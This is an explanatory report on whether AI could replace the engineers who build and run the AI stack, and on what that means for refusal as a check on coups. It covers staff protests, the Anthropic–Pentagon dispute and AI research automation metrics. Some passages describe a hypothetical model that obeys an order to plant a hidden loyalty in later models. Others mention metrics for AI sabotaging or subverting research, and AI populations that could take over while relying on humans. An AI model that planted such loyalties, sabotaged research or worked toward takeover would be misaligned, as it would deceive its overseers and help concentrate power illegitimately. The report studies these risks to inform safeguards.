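# AI that builds and maintains the AI stack without human engineers

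## The AI stack and the engineers it depends on

The AI stack is everything that produces and runs artificial intelligence: models, the software that trains and serves them, data centers, electricity, chips, and the equipment and materials used to make chips. Human engineers and technicians built it and keep it working. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, most visibly in writing software, and AI companies want them to do more. Whether AI could do all of it is partly an engineering question and partly a political one, since the people who run the stack can refuse to do so.

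If a small group, perhaps led by a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, illegally seized power and controlled the most capable models, the engineers who built those models might refuse to work for it. Design of the next model would then stop the same day, but chips already installed would keep computing for as long as they had power, cooling and working software. Most of the uncertainty is about the problems that would follow, such as a crashed server that nobody restarts, a cooling pump that fails in the third week, or a spare part that a factory abroad no longer ships.

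### Why rulers have needed other people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar note that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power over many people. They think advanced AI would end this dependence, because a ruler could fill those positions with AI systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing.

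In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson described a coup in Ghana. Soldiers took power, discontent spread through the rest of society, and the soldiers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson suggested that a junta with powerful enough AI might replace the people who would not cooperate.

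The Forethought report is mostly about armies and governments, but it also covers the staff of AI companies, who may be among the first to lose their influence. Automating AI research promises speed and wealth, competition adds pressure to do it, and executives have wide latitude over how they run their firms. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains a model to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management refuses, saying they would hurt productivity. The model later obeys an order to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which is unethical but legal. Human engineers might have refused that order or told someone about it.

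The argument is conditional, as Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can do physical work through robots, which they describe as far beyond the systems of April 2025. If that assumption holds, the conclusion more or less follows. It is still an open question whether AI can, on a given date, replace the particular people who keep it running, and the answer could easily differ between a programmer and an electrician. Davidson and his colleagues also advise companies to let employees keep their influence over AI development even once AI could replace them. That is sensible advice, but influence that a company grants by rule is weaker than influence that comes from being needed, because the company can change the rule.

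An AI replacement might also refuse. Anthropic, an AI company, has written a constitution for its model Claude, which says the model should decline to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The passage appears in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review. A constitution states what the developer intends, but it doesn't prove how the model would behave under pressure. Still, a ruler who inherits such a model may have to retrain it before it is useful, and that needs engineers unless AI can already do the retraining.

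### The layers, from models down to mines

The people who could refuse work in very different places. From the top of the stack down:

- Model research. Researchers and research engineers decide how to build the next model and what data to train it on, and they run the experiments that settle such choices. Discussions of automating AI usually have these people in mind.
- Training and serving software. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and serving means running the finished model for its users. Software engineers write the code for both, down to the small routines (kernels) that make a particular chip do its arithmetic fast.
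- Cluster operation. A cluster is a large number of chips that work together as one machine. Operations engineers schedule jobs on it, watch for failures and take the call at night when something breaks.
- The data center. Technicians swap failed parts and cables. Electricians and cooling mechanics keep the building fit for the machines inside it.
- Power. Plant operators, grid controllers and line crews keep the electricity coming, and most of them work for utilities that have many other customers.
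- Chip design. Engineers at firms such as Nvidia, or at Google for its own processors, turn the plan of a chip into patterns that a factory can print, and check those patterns for errors.
- Fabrication. Process engineers and technicians run the chip factories, or fabs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI companies use.
- Equipment and materials. Toolmakers build the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and their field engineers service these machines inside the customers' fabs. Further back come the wafer makers, the chemical plants and the mines that supply high-purity quartz.

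Any such list has to stop somewhere. This problem came up in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk between the journalist Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy behind AI from the rest of the economy, because they depend on ores, logistics and thousands of component parts. Lee added that the work is spread across many places, so if a fab needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

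The spread of engineers across firms and countries also limits a ruler's control over them. The head of an AI company employs people in the top three layers and perhaps some in the fourth. Almost everyone below works for other firms, often under another government, and a coup in one country gives its leader no authority over a toolmaker in another. But if engineers in the lower layers refuse to work, it takes longer to affect the models, because the chips already in the data center can run without next year's chips.

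Lee also imagined every employee of the semiconductor industry disappearing, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, because so much of the knowledge about particular machines and their settings is not in any textbook. This estimate was a guess, and he said he did not know the industry well. Cotra replied that companies might train AI on that knowledge beforehand, since automating the work would be profitable, or that future AI might learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by reading and experimenting. Both replies concern AI that does not exist yet.

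### Refusing to build, to maintain and to operate

"The engineers refuse" can mean several things. They can refuse to build something new, such as a stronger model, another data center or the next chip. They can refuse to maintain what exists, which covers repairs, spare parts and fixes for security holes. They can also refuse to operate it, which means starting and stopping jobs, responding to alarms and staffing the control room.

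How soon a refusal to build, operate or maintain would matter depends on the layer. Chip designers do almost nothing but build, so if they all quit, every chip in service would keep working and the loss would show only when the next generation failed to arrive. Cluster engineers build, operate and maintain, often in the same week. In a power station, a refusal to operate could matter within hours, while a refusal to maintain might go unnoticed until a component wears out.

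The effect of engineers refusing to work also depends on what the ruler still lacks. The chief executive in the Forethought scenario wants a new generation of models with a hidden allegiance, so a refusal to build them would stop him if nobody else, human or AI, could do the training. A ruler who already has obedient models, and whose police and army already rely on them, needs to keep those models running, so a refusal to build new ones threatens him much less.

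Engineers are in one way better placed than soldiers to resist a coup, because they can hinder it just by being passive. On AXRP, Davidson explained that a small part of an army can carry out a coup by seizing the important buildings, announcing over the radio that it has won, and relying on everyone else to do nothing. A data center slowly gets worse without attention, so passive engineers hurt whoever needs it to run, even if none of them dares to protest.

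### The removal test

The removal test measures dependence on a group of people by how much output falls, and how soon, if they all stop working. In 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recalled using a version of it to define full automation of AI research. Under her definition, AI has automated the research if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She called the threshold arbitrary and went on to define three milestones that need no such number.

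Her everyday example is farming. If nobody could do farm work any more, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and the harvest would be zero, as it would have been without workers in the year 1000. If farmers instead gave up all their machines and went back to medieval methods, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Machines can therefore account for nearly all of a sector's productivity and still produce nothing on their own. The same caution applies when a company announces how much of its work AI now does.

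Let *h* be the share of output that a sector loses when all the humans leave, and *m* the share it loses when all the machines go. Cotra's milestones then come out as follows:

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* drops below 100% | Machines alone produce something, however little |
| Parity | *m* exceeds *h* | Losing the machines hurts more than losing the humans |
| Supremacy | *h* drops below zero | Output rises when the humans leave |

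Farming, with *h* at 100% and *m* somewhere above 90%, has reached none of them. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human teammate now only makes a chess program play worse.

Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds. Suppose that losing the AI systems would cut a company's research output by 80% and losing the people would cut it by 60%. The company has passed parity, but a ruler whose researchers walk out would still lose more than half of the output. Whether refusal still has force therefore depends almost entirely on *h* rather than *m*.

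Cotra applies the milestones separately to AI research and AI production, which makes six in all. AI research is the work of producing better AI. AI production is the work of making and running everything the AI depends on, from fab equipment to power plants. She expects research to pass all its milestones before production reaches even adequacy. This split shows how narrow the test of firing all technical staff is. The test removes the company's researchers and the engineers who run its clusters, but it leaves every electrician, fab technician and grid operator at work, so a company could pass it and still lose power if the power company's crews stopped working.

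The test has to specify a period as well as a group. If farmers were removed the day after the harvest, nobody would go hungry for months, but if they were removed just before sowing, the damage would be done within weeks. Similarly, a data center may run normally on the first evening of a walkout, so anyone who measured *h* that evening would find it close to zero and wrongly conclude that the staff had never been necessary.

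Nobody is likely to take people out of AI research entirely just to see what happens. Cotra points out that it would be hard to notice when AI first became adequate at research, because no company would hand over its research when AI could only just manage it. When she wrote, she thought AI had not reached that point and that research without people would grind to a halt within weeks. She held this view loosely, allowing that tens of thousands of AI agents writing terrible code might push the field forward a little over years.

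### Self-sufficient AI and what a regime needs

The strictest form of the removal test removes all humans. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if all humans died at once. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that the systems would first have to keep themselves running by sending robots to repair the grid, the buildings and eventually the chips. They would then have to grow, and although more efficient software would allow some extra copies on the same hardware, after that they would need to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips and build new data centers and power stations.

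Her definition depends on what people have actually installed. An AI that could run a power plant through robots is no help if the plant has no robots when the humans disappear, though she allows that the AI might find a way around this. Similarly, a ruler facing a walkout has only the equipment already in place.

In most other respects, a human regime needs far less than self-sufficiency. It starts with some loyal people and can pay or threaten others. It doesn't need to grow forever, and may only have to keep its current models running for as long as its opponents have nothing better. Cotra similarly concedes that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. Talking to Lee, she suggested weaker milestones based on how many people an AI population needs and how skilled they must be. She argued that once the number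 falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern.

The skill workers need could matter as much as their number. Cotra and Lee discussed an arrangement in which people without specialist training wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work exactly as an AI instructs them. This AI-directed labor would let a regime replace a technician with almost anyone willing to follow orders. Lee accepted that it could become possible well before robots can do everything humans do. He thought such a society would need vastly more than a thousand of these workers, and he hoped they would not put up with it.

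In one respect, the regime is worse off than the machines in Cotra's thought experiment, where the humans are dead. Engineers who refuse are alive and know the system. They may still have the passwords, and some may try to break the system.

The assessment begins with what engineers have stopped in the past by refusing to cooperate. It then reviews the published measures of AI research automation and asks whether any of them tests what happens when the engineers are removed. Next, it covers the layers of the stack from the top down: kernels, compilers and scheduling; the running of training jobs and services; physical work in data centers and power supply; and chips and the machines that make them. This evidence makes it possible to distinguish keeping an existing system running from improving it, judge the forecasts of fully automated production, and count the people a ruler would still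 need.

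## What engineers have stopped by refusing

Technical staff have twice forced a large AI company to change course, at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023. Neither case involved a large-scale work stoppage. The two cases therefore show more about what managers feared from a refusal than about how much damage one would have done.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within the week.

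If the 747 employees had left, OpenAI would have kept its models and its contracts for computing power but had almost nobody who could train the next model or keep ChatGPT running. The letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, mentioned Microsoft's assurance that it had positions for every OpenAI employee. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that the head of the software company Salesforce was also trying to recruit them.

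OpenAI's investors were also pressing the directors to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had signalled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. It is hard to say how the staff would have fared if the investors had opposed them. The staff were also backing a chief executive against the directors who were supposed to supervise him, and loyalty of this kind would help a chief executive who was trying to seize power.

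### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Google's staff took longer to win their protest against the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to the work (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). By mid-May around a dozen had apparently resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018). On June 1 executives told the staff that Google would not renew the contract. But work would continue until March 2019, and the company had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts, The Intercept (2018) reported.

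The decision took about two months, and the work was to continue for another nine. A dozen resignations could hardly have crippled Maven, let alone Google, and most of the 4,000 presumably never worked on the project. The main thing they could withhold was goodwill, which mattered because Google had to keep hiring engineers who had plenty of other offers.

After the protest, Google published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted that pledge less than seven years later, in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The protest affected the Pentagon for longer. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I left Google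 DeepMind*.

### Protests that failed

In April 2024, Google employees in the United States held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people within days and others later. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google was still supplying Israel's military under the contract in October 2026. A sit-in by a few dozen people withholds very little work, and Google could do without all of them.

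A larger protest failed in 2026. While Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. Google signed the deal in April and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. By early May, the letter had about a thousand signatures.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had expected petitions to fail. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive the work. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures urging Dean to act and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract language. Several senior employees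 signalled that they would stand with Dean if he confronted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which was resisting a similar demand. Turner saw no sign that Dean threatened to resign before Google closed the deal. Dean left the company that summer, but nobody has publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. The theory that one irreplaceable person can stop a contract therefore remains untested.

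Others left one at a time. Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned in June, and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Liguori had stopped work alone the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and vacation. Her project was about routing electricity through power grids, so her absence took no labor away from the Pentagon. She later said that the staff should have gone on strike, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* in the newsletter HR NEWS. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew attention around the world to his warning about AI, as Hougaard (2026) reported in *Forlod sit job i protest*, but it too withdrew only one person's labor.

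Employees told Nolan they had less influence than in 2018, for several reasons. Layoffs had weakened their position, many staff did not know about the deal, and Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, reports Kirsch as saying that employment contracts forbade public criticism of the company. One engineer who had quit over Maven said that companies now think AI may replace engineers. If managers act on that belief, staff can lose bargaining power well before AI can do their jobs.

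The work had also changed since Maven, which was a single project that engineers could decline to join. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so anyone who improves it improves it for every customer, and engineers can't see what a customer does with it under a classified contract. An engineer who objects to one use can avoid contributing to it only by refusing to work on the model at all.

### When the company refuses

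The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On February 27, 2026, he instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

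The Pentagon replaced Anthropic the same day. Altman announced late that day that OpenAI would put its models on the classified network, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported. OpenAI's employees and customers objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Within days the company published new terms intended to keep its models out of domestic surveillance, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The objections changed the contract's wording, but OpenAI remained the Pentagon's supplier.

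A month later the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Rita Lin, the judge in California who heard the case, later found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models running in national security systems. Anthropic could withhold new versions and new contracts, but apparently it could not turn off the models it had already delivered.

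The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic. On August 27 Lin found for the company on four of five claims and ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against it for its public statements, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another statute. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive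 since 2018.

A company can refuse a government quickly, because only its leaders have to agree. But this offers no protection if those leaders are seizing power themselves or side with the ruler. Staff can still refuse in those cases if enough of them act together, which Google's employees have not managed since 2018.

### Where the leverage came from

OpenAI's staff were in a very strong position because the company could not replace their skills in a week, almost all of them acted at once, and a rich employer was ready to hire them. Google's staff in 2018 had numbers and a good job market. In 2024 there were too few protesters. In 2026 many signed, but few were willing to leave, and those few left on different dates. With so few cases the evidence is only suggestive, but a credible threat to leave together seems to matter more than the number of names on a petition.

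The law helped Anthropic more than it helped employees. Anthropic invoked its right to free speech, and a judge enforced it. The OpenAI staff relied on little more than the freedom to resign. DeepMind workers who sought union recognition in May 2026 asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which suggests they did not think they had one.

A coup would take away some of these advantages. A ruler might ignore the courts or forbid essential staff to resign, and rival employers in the same country might be afraid to hire them. Engineers' scarce skills and ability to act together would still give them leverage, although organizing would be dangerous. A coup would probably also outrage many engineers who accept military contracts, but these protests don't show how many there are.

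None of these refusals shows what would break without engineers, because no company lost enough engineers to find out. In the closest cases, someone else removed them. American export controls led toolmakers to pull their service staff out of Chinese chip factories, and Twitter's new owner dismissed most of its workforce.

### Whether AI could refuse in the engineers' place

If AI replaces the engineers, it might also refuse the orders they would have refused. Forethought recommends that developers require this in the model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave. It says AI systems in general should follow the law, and systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into another model. Only the second rule would cover the order in Forethought's scenario, which was legal.

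The rule would apply when one generation of models helps to build the next. If the current research model refuses to insert the loyalty, a chief executive has to find people who will do it or change the model first. In one respect, this check could be stronger than refusal by engineers, who have to find each other and trust that the rest will sign too. Copies of a model have no jobs to lose and would tend to refuse alike because they share the same training.

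But whoever controls training can remove a model's refusal from every copy with a single round of retraining, whereas a chief executive who wins over one engineer still has to deal with the others. If the company keeps a version of the model without safeguards, he may not need to retrain anything, which is why Forethought wants security strong enough to keep senior executives from accessing such versions.

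Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to power. It replies that some, such as government oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces, can't be removed by one person alone. It also hopes that safeguards would prevent the opportunity that tempts a leader in the first place. Both replies are reasonable while other institutions still work, but they are much weaker against a head of state who already controls the overseers.

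The value of an AI's refusal depends on how many people it takes to undo it. If the ruler has the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), the training code and enough chips, a small team could probably retrain it to comply. That team is still some check on the ruler, because each member could refuse or tell someone. But it is a much weaker check than a technical staff of hundreds, and even that check disappears if the ruler has another capable model that will do the retraining.

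In 2026, governments were already bargaining over refusals. In a contract document it released, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Both sides say the final agreement does not contain the phrase. A lawyer told Nolan that Google's deal requires the company to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use.

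The appeals court in the Anthropic case counted the restrictions built into Claude as support for labeling the company a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could now bring the same label, MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. A developer that wants to sell to the government now has a reason to build models that refuse less.

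A rule that AI must follow the law would also change whenever the law did, and a ruler who has seized power can rewrite the law. Forethought's advice that governments buy military AI from several providers has a similar weakness. It would stop any one company from planting a hidden loyalty throughout the armed forces, but having several suppliers also let the Pentagon replace Anthropic the day after the company refused.

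## What AI research automation metrics count

Several published measures estimate how much of engineers' work AI has taken over. Most are fractions, such as a share of code or a share of spending, so their meaning depends on what the total includes and who decides which part of it AI did. The total nearly always covers only the company's research organization and leaves out people who work at power stations and chip factories.

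*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) lists a broad range of possible measures. It divides AI research and development into four activities: thinking up and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Running experiments includes spreading a job over many machines and watching it for signs of failure, so the definition covers some cluster operation, but not the building, the electricity or the chips.

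The list has 14 metrics in four groups:

- Experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems. They cover scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI working alone with people and with mixed teams, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score. Two more test whether a company's controls would catch an AI that sabotaged research, and how prone models are to such behavior.
- Survey metrics rely on what researchers report. One is how much AI speeds up their work, and the other is how far AI took part in major decisions such as launching a training run.
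- Operational metrics track daily work: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- Organizational metrics are researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, the capital share of research spending, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

Chan and colleagues want to know whether automation speeds up AI progress and whether people can still oversee it. They did not design their list to measure what would stop if the staff left, though the four organizational metrics come close to doing so. Much of the list is still a proposal. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, information about automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and these releases are patchy.

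### Benchmarks and METR's time horizons

A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and usually an automatic test that marks each attempt right or wrong. Chan and colleagues name several relevant to AI research. SWE-bench uses real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions, and PaperBench tests whether an AI can replicate published papers from scratch. Most tasks in such benchmarks are software engineering, and few involve choosing what to research.

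Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

METR's time horizon is harder to exhaust because it measures the length of tasks. METR hired programmers and timed them on each task, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a Python tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom kernels for Nvidia chips, takes a human programmer about eight hours. METR then runs AI models on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2 and around three hours for GPT-5.

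A model's horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, the longest horizon Chan and colleagues could cite was 1 hour and 10 minutes. A manager who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% figure.

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model may finish much faster.

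METR's time horizon covers only computer tasks with a clear test of success. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho argue that this misses much of what research involves. They write that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. The horizon also leaves out the work of people who respond to alarms or handle equipment.

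### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Alphabet said in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of new code at Google, a figure Chan and colleagues repeat. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The Decoder, a technology news site, put Claude's share above 90% in its headline on Anthropic's essay. The two figures for Claude can both be right if they are shares of different totals, for instance if one total includes code that nobody merges.

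Companies calculate these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI and people often write parts of the same piece of work, so a company may need special tracking to tell who wrote what. The coding-tool maker Cursor has proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code. Comparing Google's 50% with Anthropic's 80% means little until companies adopt something like it.

AI's share of the code doesn't by itself show whether engineers write less by hand, because the total also grows. Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. If an engineer used to write 100 lines by hand and now ships 800, the engineer still writes 160 lines if Claude writes 80% of them, and 80 lines if Claude writes 90%. Anthropic's engineers have probably not started writing more by hand.

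Code share leaves out work that produces no code, and some of that work has grown. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls human code review the new bottleneck and links this to Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. A reviewer who reads Claude's code adds nothing to the human share, although the code may not be used without that review. Code share also counts the scripts that cluster engineers write but not their work finding out why a machine has stopped responding.

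### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures more than code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, whose researchers had tried to list everything that AI research involves. They based their list on O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, which describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. O\*NET's entry for computer researchers was too vague to use for AI research. For example, it lists the task of analyzing problems and developing solutions involving "computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly anything an AI engineer does.

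Epoch AI's own list has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The "run" category includes watching training runs, keeping large clusters healthy and quickly recoverable, and keeping models available to users, so it covers cluster operation as well as research. Denain and his colleagues rated how far current AI automates each task, and they admit that the ratings are quite subjective. Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5:

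| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Lookups, brainstorming, polishing text | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the task and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Large chunks of the task | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
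| AL5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For work to count as AL5, the AI has to notice a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help.

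*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, all from July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

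Claude itself rated how much of the work it did. A model might overrate its part, or it might miss unrecorded help that people gave each other in conversation. The direction of the error is hard to guess, and outsiders cannot yet check it. Anthropic calls the measures a prototype. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its own employees get.

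The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is partly an effect of the scale. The August figures imply that more than 64% of the work is at AL3, one step below AL4. When so many tasks are near a boundary, a moderate improvement in the model can move many of them across it. The change must still reflect real progress, since people direct the work less closely at each higher level.

Whether the index covers the staff who keep the clusters running depends on what Anthropic counts as model development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineering for a new model as including writing code and setting up infrastructure, so the sample probably includes some cluster work. But Anthropic borrowed Epoch AI's scale and made its own list of tasks, so the sample may not include everything in Epoch AI's "run" category. The 26% is also a single figure for the whole company, so it doesn't show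 how much of the cluster work Claude led.

The sample comes only from Anthropic's own records. A technician at a cloud company who replaces a failed part in a server that Anthropic rents does not report the repair in Anthropic's Slack. The people who supply the electricity or make the chips don't report their work there either, so none of this work could lower the 26%.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

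OpenAI released its own figures eleven days before Anthropic did. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

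A ratio of 3.1 means that agents run for nearly 25 hours for each eight-hour human day. One agent running around the clock reaches three agent-workdays, and four agents running side by side get there in six hours. The ratio measures how much researchers use agents but not how much useful work they get in return, because an agent stuck on a bug for eight hours counts as much as one that fixes it in that time.

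OpenAI also reported that its median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices it charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, these amounts would come to $150,000 and $1.75 million, and the larger sum is probably more than most engineers' salaries. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

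Figures on task success are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure excludes tasks where an agent failed and a person had to do the work instead.

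OpenAI classified the agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories, and output rose in all of them between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the output. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

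Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. OpenAI wrote in a later post, *The work now within reach*, that teams use agents to solve infrastructure problems that once needed specialist support. This suggests that agents now do some of the work of the staff who keep the research computers usable, though the drop in questions could also leave those staff with only the harder problems.

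OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including some people who build research infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures leave out cluster staff in other departments and everyone at the companies that supply its computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, and that data on the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret.

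In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by September. It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

### Headcount, computing power, capital and permissions

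Chan and colleagues' four organizational metrics come closest to measuring dependence on people, because they concern how a company allocates its staff, money and authority.

Headcount is the most direct metric. A company that produces the same research with fewer researchers presumably needs fewer of them. Chan and colleagues would break the number down by team and seniority and also track how far performance varies, since AI tools may widen the gap between the best researchers and the rest. Their count excludes people who build products on top of models, and business, operational, marketing and legal staff. This makes sense for measuring research, but a company could cut its researchers by half and hire twice as many people to run its data centers, and the metric would show only the cut.

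Headcount can also rise as automation advances, because until AI can do everything, it tends to make the remaining human work more valuable. Funding and the job market affect hiring too, so neither a falling nor a steady headcount is strong evidence of how much work AI has automated.

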